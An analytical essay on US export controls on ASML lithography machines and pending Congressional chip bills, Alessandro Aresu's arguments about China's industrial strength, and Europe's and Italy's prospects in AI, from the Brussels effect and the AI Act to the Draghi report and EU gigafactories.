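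Foundries inside China, such as SMIC, need lithography machines from ASML. Van der Lugt (2024) recounts in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* that the Dutch government approved an export license for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in 2018, and that the United States pressed it to reconsider. Restrictions on ASML's most advanced machines date from 2019. Chinese foundries kept buying older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and Washington then sought to restrict those too. According to The Next Web (2024), the Netherlands tightened its rules in September 2023 after months of American lobbying. A month later, the United States extended its controls to another DUV model if it contained any American-made parts.

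In September 2024 the Dutch government took back from Washington the licensing of two older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i. The new Dutch rules copied American wording in the passages on lithography, according to a Reuters report on the site XM.

Lithography machines also need spare parts, software and visiting engineers. A ban on maintenance would slowly reduce what Chinese factories can already make, while a ban on new machines leaves the old ones running. Lim (2024) reported in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* that by April 2024 Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from repairing advanced tools in China. TechSpot wrote that restrictions that month had already barred ASML from servicing some machines. If so, the ban was partial, because Congress is still arguing about maintenance in December 2026.

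### The bills of December 2026

Congress is debating the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which has supporters in both parties. Under the version that IO+ described in October in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), ASML could no longer supply Chinese customers with chip machines or maintain the ones they have, and stood to lose as much as $9 billion in sales. Negotiators have since softened it. Faisal reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would need American permission to service restricted tools, and that allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

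Two other bills would accompany it. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers, and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

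The sponsors want all three bills included in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Leaders of both chambers had already agreed to it, but none of the three had become law as of 4 December.

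The same day, Scott's committee questioned Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks, the main sponsor of the Overwatch bill, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a similar measure the year before and now claimed to support his. Both Faisal and PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) identify Huang as Nvidia's chief executive at the time of the hearing, which casts doubt on the November reports that he had resigned.

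Allied governments object to the MATCH Act because it would let the US decide their export policy. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, later called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The dispute is real, although People's Daily Online, as a Chinese state outlet, has good reason to play it up.

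### Aresu on whether the controls work

Aresu discussed the controls in January 2023, three months after they began, in the interview that opened the *Grand Continent* series on political capitalisms at war. The other guest was Louis de Catheu, an analyst at a French public institution. Aresu said the United States was using its dominance of the upstream end of the chip supply chain to put Chinese industry in a "straitjacket" by denying China the intellectual property and machines it needs to operate and grow. De Catheu added that the American rules also affect allies whose products contain American components. He said this was causing friction with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the Dutch protests of 2026 support his claim.

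"Straitjacket" describes what the controls are meant to do. Aresu does not say whether China will get out of it, or when.

Aresu discussed the subject around the beginning of 2026 in several posts on ASML in his newsletter, *Capitalismo politico*. He begins the two posts on China with Jay Lathrop, an American pioneer of photolithography. He then turns to the Chinese physicist Xie Xide and to Jiang Zemin, who later led the Communist Party, to place today's projects in a longer history of Chinese "techno-warriors". If the effort is that old, American controls may have hastened it but did not start it.

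In a later article, *I tell you about ASML's future, between Washington and Beijing*, Aresu expects the back-and-forth over export controls and technical assistance to continue for months and years, and to shape relations between the United States, China and the European Union. His forecast doesn't cover how long the controls can hold China back.

In these writings, Aresu gives no overall verdict on whether the controls work and does not estimate their cost. His 2025 book, *La Cina ha vinto* ("China has won"), is about Chinese industry and talent in general, though its title could easily be mistaken for a verdict that the controls failed. His 2026 writing on lithography suggests that they have not failed.

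### ASML and the Chinese machine of July 2026

ASML is the hardest test of the idea that China can make everything. In *State and prospects of the challenge to Asml's monopoly*, an article for Startmag, Aresu writes that the company has decades of know-how in optics, precision mechanics, chemistry, measurement, maintenance and software, and works very closely with its suppliers and customers. A rival that built a working prototype would still lack most of this, and chipmakers need a machine precise enough for industrial production.

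Some essential parts of ASML's supply chain are in the United States. Aresu attributes this to the company's history and to American research programs. A plant in San Diego, for example, makes the light source for ASML's EUV machines. These American parts give Washington much of its legal power over ASML, a Dutch company. Even so, Aresu thinks it is in Washington's interest to back a few projects that are unlikely to succeed but might reduce American dependence on ASML.

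Three start-ups are trying to replace or improve ASML's lithography machines. The American company Substrate, founded by the Briton James Proud, has money from Peter Thiel and from the CIA's venture fund. xLight, in Palo Alto, wants to improve the light source in ASML's machines rather than replace them, and has the support of Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel. Lace Lithography, in Norway, hopes to print with beams of helium atoms instead of light. Aresu considers all three to be at an early stage and wonders whether their funding will outlast the present political interest. He recalls Lyncean Technologies, a Californian challenger that went bankrupt in 2022.

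Aresu is sure that the Chinese projects will survive, because Beijing considers a less vulnerable supply chain an existential matter. But he judged that the announced Chinese alternatives to ASML seemed "for now, far from concrete production capacity". His example was the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, which Reuters revealed in December 2025 and called China's Manhattan Project.

In late July 2026, apparently after Aresu wrote this, Reuters reported that China had begun mass-producing a homegrown immersion DUV lithography machine. A layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer lets it print smaller patterns than a dry DUV machine can. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company with no website, makes the machine and took in teams from two older lithography firms. Reuters' source said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's models, according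 to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The Shenzhen EUV prototype, a separate machine, remains years from production.

The news weakens Aresu's broader remark about Chinese alternatives, since one of them has now reached chipmakers' factories, but it does not contradict his judgment about EUV. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that chipmakers were validating them. The "28nm" in the program's name refers to a generation of chips that TSMC first mass-produced in 2011.

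In *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, a Reuters analysis from the same week, Sterling compared the Chinese plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 with the 131 immersion systems that ASML shipped in 2025. Analysts at JPMorgan thought the damage to ASML would be limited even in the medium term. Investors were more nervous, and ASML lost over €60 billion of its market value in two days, more than six times the revenue it expected from China in a year. Sterling reports that ASML expected China to bring in about €9 billion in 2026, or 20% of its revenue, compared with about 16% in the first half of the year.

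DUV machines matter for AI because they can make more advanced chips than their design suggests. A factory can draw finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, each time with part of the pattern. Christophe Fouquet, who heads ASML, said in September 2024 that Chinese companies would use this method to reach the 7-, 5- and eventually 3-nanometer generations, beyond the limits Washington had set. He also expected each wafer to yield ever fewer working chips, so that the method would be an engineering feat but make no commercial sense. Profit matters less to a government than to a company, so Beijing can pay for the wasted silicon if it wants AI chips badly enough, although the waste also limits how many chips it gets.

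Van der Lugt, the Dutch researcher who described the 2018 license, sees the July machine as a consequence of American policy. She told Sterling that the export controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". Chinese foundries would normally reject a slower machine that costs them more per chip, but they may accept it if the United States could cut off sales or repairs of the better one. Their orders then give a Chinese maker money and practice. ASML improved its DUV machines this way over two decades.

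She is probably right about the customers, but she can't attribute China's ambition to make its own chips to the controls, because Beijing already had targets for this by 2018, when Aresu wrote about them. A fair account of the controls would have to compare how many years China has spent without EUV machines with how many years sooner a protected Chinese industry will catch up. Nobody knows the second number, which also matters for the MATCH Act, since the act would cut off the machines that Aishengna is trying to replace.

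### *La Cina ha vinto*

Aresu's 2025 book is 144 pages long and reads more like a novel than a treatise. He writes as Wang Huning, a political scientist who has advised three Chinese leaders and is now one of the Party's top leaders himself. In 1988, as a young professor, Wang spent six months in the United States. He visited dozens of cities and universities, took notes on the country's companies, consumers and homeless, and turned them into *America against America* (1991). Chinese officials still read that book to understand their rival, according to Perulli (2025), in *La Cina ha vinto?*. Writing as Wang lets Aresu show Western readers how a clever and unsentimental opponent might see their countries.

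The argument rests on factories and people. Aresu describes BYD, an electric-car maker in Shenzhen with a million employees, and Xiaomi, which makes a car every 76 seconds and a smartphone every 60. He links such companies to Xi Jinping's belief that industry comes before every other sector. A chapter on the "war for talent" includes pages of names of Chinese students and scholars in American research. In it, Wang jokes that computing has divided the world into two classes, Asians (mostly Chinese) and Asian Americans (also mostly Chinese). In Perulli's reading, the conclusion is that America's days are numbered unless it keeps drawing on Chinese talent.

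The slogan "China has won" comes from Michael Froman, a former US trade representative. Aresu explained his use of it in a lecture at the Archiginnasio library. This account of the lecture relies on a machine-made summary, Lara Notes' *China has won*. According to the summary, China won because it turned knowledge into power and strategy into reality, and it now has twice the manufacturing output of the United States. The wording isn't Aresu's, but the meaning agrees with what reviewers found in the book. "Won" refers to the capacity to make things and to train the people who make them. The summary also describes the victory as temporary, because China's population will start to put it at a disadvantage in about fifteen years.

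In *La Cina ha vinto*, a favorable review that mistakenly calls Aresu "Dario", Giuntini (2026) thinks the book proves its case page after page. Giuntini values it most for setting aside the idea of an ideological clash between democracy and authoritarianism. That idea comes easily to people who remember the Cold War, which is a poor comparison for trade as well. The Western allies ran their controls on the Soviet bloc through a joint committee, CoCom, and the Soviet Union was never a major exporter of manufactured goods. China assembles much of the West's electronics and provides a fifth of ASML's revenue, so controls on China cost the countries that impose them far more than the Soviet controls did.

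Perulli doubts that a country can win when so much of its population is missing from the story. Aresu dedicates the book to the Chinese researchers and workers "who made our digital life possible", but Perulli says it leaves out the people who assemble phones in Shenzhen and sleep in factory dormitories. He says it also omits youth unemployment of around 20% and the migrant workers who lack full rights in the cities where they live, some 300 million by the estimates he cites. He objects that the pages on Taiwan recount old debating contests between Chinese and Taiwanese universities when he believes a real war is being prepared.

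These omissions are serious, but they weaken the book's portrait of China more than its thesis. Britain, for example, led the world in manufacturing while its workers lived in misery. Unemployment is more relevant to the thesis, because a country that trains more graduates than it can employ wastes part of the advantage Aresu attributes to it.

AI itself is the best evidence against the title. At the end of 2026, American companies still have the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The most advanced chips still require EUV machines, which China can't buy and can't yet build. Chinese buyers also pay smugglers for Nvidia computers or rent Nvidia's chips in other countries' data centers, presumably because they can't get enough equally good chips from Chinese factories.

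## Europe's and Italy's place in the contest

Aresu does not expect Europe to become a third pole of AI beside the United States and China, even though European companies can legally buy the Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers have to smuggle, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. When Reda asked him in 2024 whether Europe could still play a significant role, he said no, and that he had been explaining why since his 2020 book. Startmag ran an interview with him that October under the headline *L'Ue non sarà il "terzo polo" dell'Intelligenza artificiale fra Usa e Cina* ("The EU will not be AI's 'third pole' between the US and China").

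### Why Aresu rules out a third pole

Aresu first points out that Asia has far more people than Europe, many of them well educated, and that electronics supply chains are established there. Europe has made almost no smartphones since Apple "killed" Nokia. It has no equivalent of Samsung or of Taiwan's system of training and production, and it can't match India's scale or low costs. He told Reda that Europeans should not be "racist" toward the rest of the planet by assuming that a few hundred million people count for as much as billions.

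Population can't be the main reason, though, because the United States has about 100 million fewer people than the EU, and Taiwan has only 23 million. Aresu's point about companies explains more. He says Europe would matter more if it attracted talent as America does, but it lacks competitive companies for talented people to join. Those companies also need talent to grow, which makes the problem hard to solve. But it is a matter of policy and investment, so Europe has a better chance of solving it than of changing its population.

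He also blames European investors. American individuals, funds and companies financed innovation, he says, while European money went into property and safer businesses. Europe therefore lost out in the digital revolution, most visibly in cloud computing, where companies rent computing power and storage from providers. According to a study for the European Parliament, cited in *Sovranità tecnologica*, about four fifths of European spending on cloud services and software goes to non-European suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70% of the EU's cloud market.

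Newer figures fit this account less well. According to Making Pharma Industry, the 2025 AI Index puts AI investment in Europe at over $19 billion in 2024, up 60% in a year and about double China's total. Europe also produced 15.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023, well ahead of the United States. The investment comparison probably understates China, since it leaves out state money and much of what companies such as Alibaba spend internally. But if Europe had more private capital than China and a lot of research, it probably lacked companies that could turn both into leading models.

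Defense limits Europe's choices too. Aresu argues that countries that have left their security to the United States for decades can't side with China or do as they please. They will stay tied to the American system, and their freedom within it will depend on their skills, their armed forces and whether they have companies that others need.

Aresu's most original argument, in his 2023 paper for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, concerns the EU's treaty. Article 4 leaves national security to each member state. If security reasoning spreads into trade, data and technology, as he expects, more and more of economic policy will fall to 27 governments with different interests. States without chip companies will want something in return for paying into a common chip fund. Expanding the scope of national security therefore strengthens Washington and Beijing but divides the EU. The *Brussels Economic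 Security Review* (2026) similarly predicts that some governments will balk at instructions from Brussels on matters they regard as national security.

### De-risking and the Chinese market

The EU has described its approach to China as "de-risking" since 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the term. Berggren's *De-risky business* explains that it means reducing vulnerabilities while keeping trade open. A government identifies goods that come from too few suppliers and tries to find other suppliers. Aresu prefers this to "decoupling", a general separation of the two economies, but he calls de-risking "just a word" until Europe acts on it.

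He sees large European companies' dependence on Chinese customers as the obstacle. China became the world's largest car market in 2009, and European carmakers put access to it above everything else. They formed joint ventures and transferred technology, confident that they would keep an edge, while Beijing openly planned to replace them. He told Reda that Volkswagen was convinced the Chinese would go on buying its cars indefinitely. He therefore thinks de-risking can't achieve much while companies keep making investments that deepen the dependence.

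Aresu predicted that Europe would struggle to both shut out Chinese electric cars to protect its own industry and accept the dominance of companies such as BYD in exchange for factories and jobs. The EU has since tried to do both. It imposed extra duties on electric cars from China in October 2024, and BYD chose Hungary for a European plant. The two policies are more compatible than he thought, because a tariff gives foreign carmakers a reason to build inside the EU.

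His warning about the industry itself has held up better. Pinol reports in *Battle Lost For EU Car Industry* that Alessandro Fontana, head of research at the Italian business lobby Confindustria, said in February 2026 that European carmakers could no longer close the gap with China in scale, price and technology. Italian imports of Chinese cars had risen 300% in three years, though from a low base. Fontana added that energy costs threatened the survival of Europe's chemical industry. As a lobby, Confindustria has reasons to overstate the danger, but Aresu worried about the same two industries in 2023.

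### The Brussels effect and the AI Act

Many Europeans hope that the EU can shape AI through its rules even if it doesn't build the leading systems. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and set out the full theory in a 2020 book of that title. A company has to follow EU rules to sell in Europe. If making separate versions of a product costs more than making one that meets the strictest rules, the company will apply those rules everywhere, even without a treaty.

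Bradford sets five conditions for the Brussels effect. The market must be large, its regulators capable and its rules strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and companies must find it costly to treat regions differently. The standard example is GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Il Sole 24 Ore credits it with making Europe a global "standard-setter", but calls the Brussels effect very controversial and points to the cost of compliance.

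Aresu told Reda that the theory is wrong and a waste of time and energy. Europe grows more slowly than other regions, so its market matters less each year, and he considers it illogical to claim that the size of that market guides the world's choices. But companies compare what they earn in Europe with what compliance costs, and a market of some 450 million fairly rich consumers still justifies a high cost. His premise shows only that the effect should weaken over time.

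The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Developers must document their models and have a copyright policy, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. No large Chinese developer was among the initial signatories.

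Most of this supports Bradford. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a risk assessment written for Brussels covers the same model in California. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the act became law, so the code partly reflects what they were already doing. Meta also showed that a developer can avoid the effect by restricting access by region, which is easier than dividing training by region. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the license denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use those that handle images as well as text.

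American pressure is a bigger threat to the Brussels effect than slow growth. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. In November the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The threat may not have been the cause, since European companies had also asked for a delay. Still, Aresu's point about dependence on the United States is a better argument against the Brussels effect than the one he uses, because it is hard for Europe to regulate American companies while it relies on their country for defense and computing power.

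He also says that rules burden European industry. Bradford disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), where she blames Europe's lag on a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. Her list is close to Aresu's list of talent, capital and companies. If those are the real causes, repealing rules would help only a little.

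The Brussels think tank Bruegel offers a third view in *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026). It argues that Europe can gain most from sound regulation and from adopting the best AI available anywhere, and less from developing its own. This agrees with Aresu about the third pole but not about regulation. Aresu judges regulation almost entirely by whether it gives Europe an advantage, but a law that protects Europeans from a faulty medical AI system is worth having even if nobody abroad copies it.

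### What Aresu recommends

In 2023 Aresu was less sure that regulation did harm. His paper proposes a "Committee on Stupid Regulation", made up only of technology entrepreneurs and researchers who had founded companies, to determine whether European rules burden innovation too much. If they do, the EU should lift them, and if they don't, everyone should drop the stereotype. The proposal is half serious, but the committee's members would be subject to the rules themselves, so they would probably conclude that the burden is too great.

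The paper also recommends more funding for companies that have outgrown their first funding, from public bodies such as the European Investment Bank and from pension funds, insurers and large companies. Aresu notes that ASML owed its success partly to raising private capital at the right moments. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the kind of bet he had criticized European companies for not making.

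With Reda, he argued that Europe should identify every industrial niche where it has not clearly lost its place, including advanced electronics, industrial gases and chemicals, and should cut the regulatory burden and invest more in those niches. He also argued that it should digitize its traditional industries. MERICS, a German research institute on China, likewise notes that European companies control chokepoints in advanced chipmaking and other technologies.

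But niches can lose their value. In an article for Start Magazine's *L'era delle macchine pensanti* (2025), Aresu counts the chipmakers Infineon, STM and NXP among the losers of the AI boom. They have no significant role in the AI supply chain and depend on a Chinese car market where local rivals are growing. One of these rivals, InnoScience, is advancing in gallium nitride, a material for power chips. Aresu thinks European chemicals and machinery still matter. The Netherlands hosts a chokepoint in ASML, but its quarrel with Washington over the company shows that the Dutch don't fully control it.

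Aresu cites Lidl as a success in cloud computing, a field where Europe is far behind. The supermarket's owner, the German Schwarz Group, built a cloud service for its own stores and then began selling it to other customers. Thousands of shops gave the service steady demand before it had any outside business, an advantage that a start-up competing with Amazon lacks. In November 2025 the group announced an €11 billion data center in eastern Germany. Few European companies are big enough to do the same alone, but car and machine makers might do it together.

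Everything else depends on people, so Aresu wants easier visas, retraining for workers in declining industries and better scientific education. He praises Marian Verhelst, a chip researcher in Leuven who gives schoolteachers free training on how to explain what engineers do and has reached 15,000 students that way.

### Italy

Italy shows how far security reasoning can spread in a country that is not a great power. Its 2012 investment screening law, known as "golden power", lets the government block deals in strategic industries or set conditions on them. In 2021, as Aresu's theory would predict, Draghi's government used it to stop a Chinese company from buying LPE, a maker of chip equipment near Milan. In 2025 the next government used it to impose conditions on UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM, although both banks are based in Milan.

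The study *Effetti istituzionali e strutturali dell'espansione dei golden powers* describes how the golden power grew from an exceptional defense against foreign takeovers into a means of control over nearly the whole economy. In *Il golden power nell'età della competizione globale* (2026), the business association Assonime accepts that the power is necessary but warns that it restricts basic economic freedoms and can put off foreign investors, whom Italy also needs for its security. Another study, *Il controllo degli investimenti esteri nell'ordinamento dell'Unione europea* (2026), criticizes the wide discretion of Italian governments and calls for a binding European model. Adopting one would require persuading governments to give up some of the control that Article 4 leaves them.

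In his 2023 paper, Aresu mentions screening in Europe only as something that member states already coordinate. He says more about education in Italy, and told Reda that low digital skills make it harder for Italians to find their way in this period. By the EU's measure, about 46% of Italians had at least basic digital skills in 2023, compared with 56% of EU residents. He admires Il Cielo Itinerante ("The Wandering Sky"), an association that takes telescopes and science workshops to children in poor areas and had reached more than 2,000 of them in 60 communities by 2023. His research-policy work for the government deals with the same problem on a larger scale.

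Italy's main stake in the chip industry is STM, which the Italian and French states partly own, so STM's weak position in AI is Italy's problem too. Alessio Butti, the government's undersecretary for innovation, is more hopeful. In the same issue of Start Magazine, he says European AI can compete in manufacturing, robotics, health and energy by being reliable and following clear rules. He cites Italy's AI law of September 2025 and its €1 billion fund. But the results he points to are new data centers from Amazon and Microsoft, which bring investment to Italy without reducing its dependence on American companies.

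### The Draghi report, the gigafactories and Dublin

Draghi's September 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness supports much of Aresu's diagnosis. Draghi estimates that the EU needs €750–800 billion of extra investment a year. He considers it too late to build general rivals to the American cloud companies and recommends using AI in industries where Europe is already strong. Aresu cites the report's data on the cloud, but he had advised Draghi in government, so their agreement is not entirely independent. Draghi proposes a huge program because he thinks Europe can recover, whereas Aresu told Reda that nothing will bring Europe back to the center of the world. A year after the report, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, found that the EU had fully carried out only about 11% of Draghi's recommendations.

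The European Commission rejects Aresu's view. Its *Piano d'azione per il continente dell'IA* (2025) declares the EU determined to become a world leader in AI. The plan includes AI "gigafactories", large computing centers that would let European developers train advanced models. Euronews' *Vertice Ue a Dublino* (2026) reports that EU leaders discussed AI with Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Geoffrey Hinton in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Von der Leyen said there that Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion and needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (November 2026).

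In 2019 officials floated a €100 billion European Future Fund to create rivals to the digital giants, and four years later Aresu found Europe having the same debate. The gigafactories are further along than that proposal, but their €30 billion is about a quarter of what OpenAI alone has raised. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, says that the EU has largely copied the American model with limited investment.

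The gigafactories also need chips. In his Start Magazine article, Aresu describes state-funded data centers as a growing group of Nvidia customers, which Jensen Huang courted with the slogan "sovereign AI". Seven new centers full of American GPUs would give European researchers more compute, on machines that no foreign cloud company could switch off. But Europe would still rely on the United States for chips and would need the US government's consent to buy new ones.

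Euronews reported in *Europa ha 12-18 mesi per colmare il gap IA* (2026) that the EU's envoy for industrial AI gave Europe 12 to 18 months to close the gap with the United States and China. The envoy asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (November 2026), the plan aims for 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 and concentrates on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. The simpler rules and the focus on existing industries are in line with Aresu's views, but the 15% target is an attempt to make Europe a third pole, which he rules out.

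Aresu's verdict on Europe has hardly changed since 2024, but his view of regulation has shifted. He told Reda that talk of the Brussels effect would reinforce Europe's decline. A year later he told Making Pharma Industry that relying on rules was a "pointless" strategy, though "not necessarily harmful". In a podcast from around spring 2026, he said that Europe needs political capitalism rather than a naive liberalism, according to a machine-made summary by Lara Notes. He added that Italy once had state capitalism in IRI, a public holding company founded in 1933. If the summary is accurate, Aresu now recommends to Europe an approach he used mainly to describe in other powers. Italy could act on that advice faster than the EU because it already has golden power and state shareholdings, but by his own estimate of its people and capital, it is far too small to do so alone.
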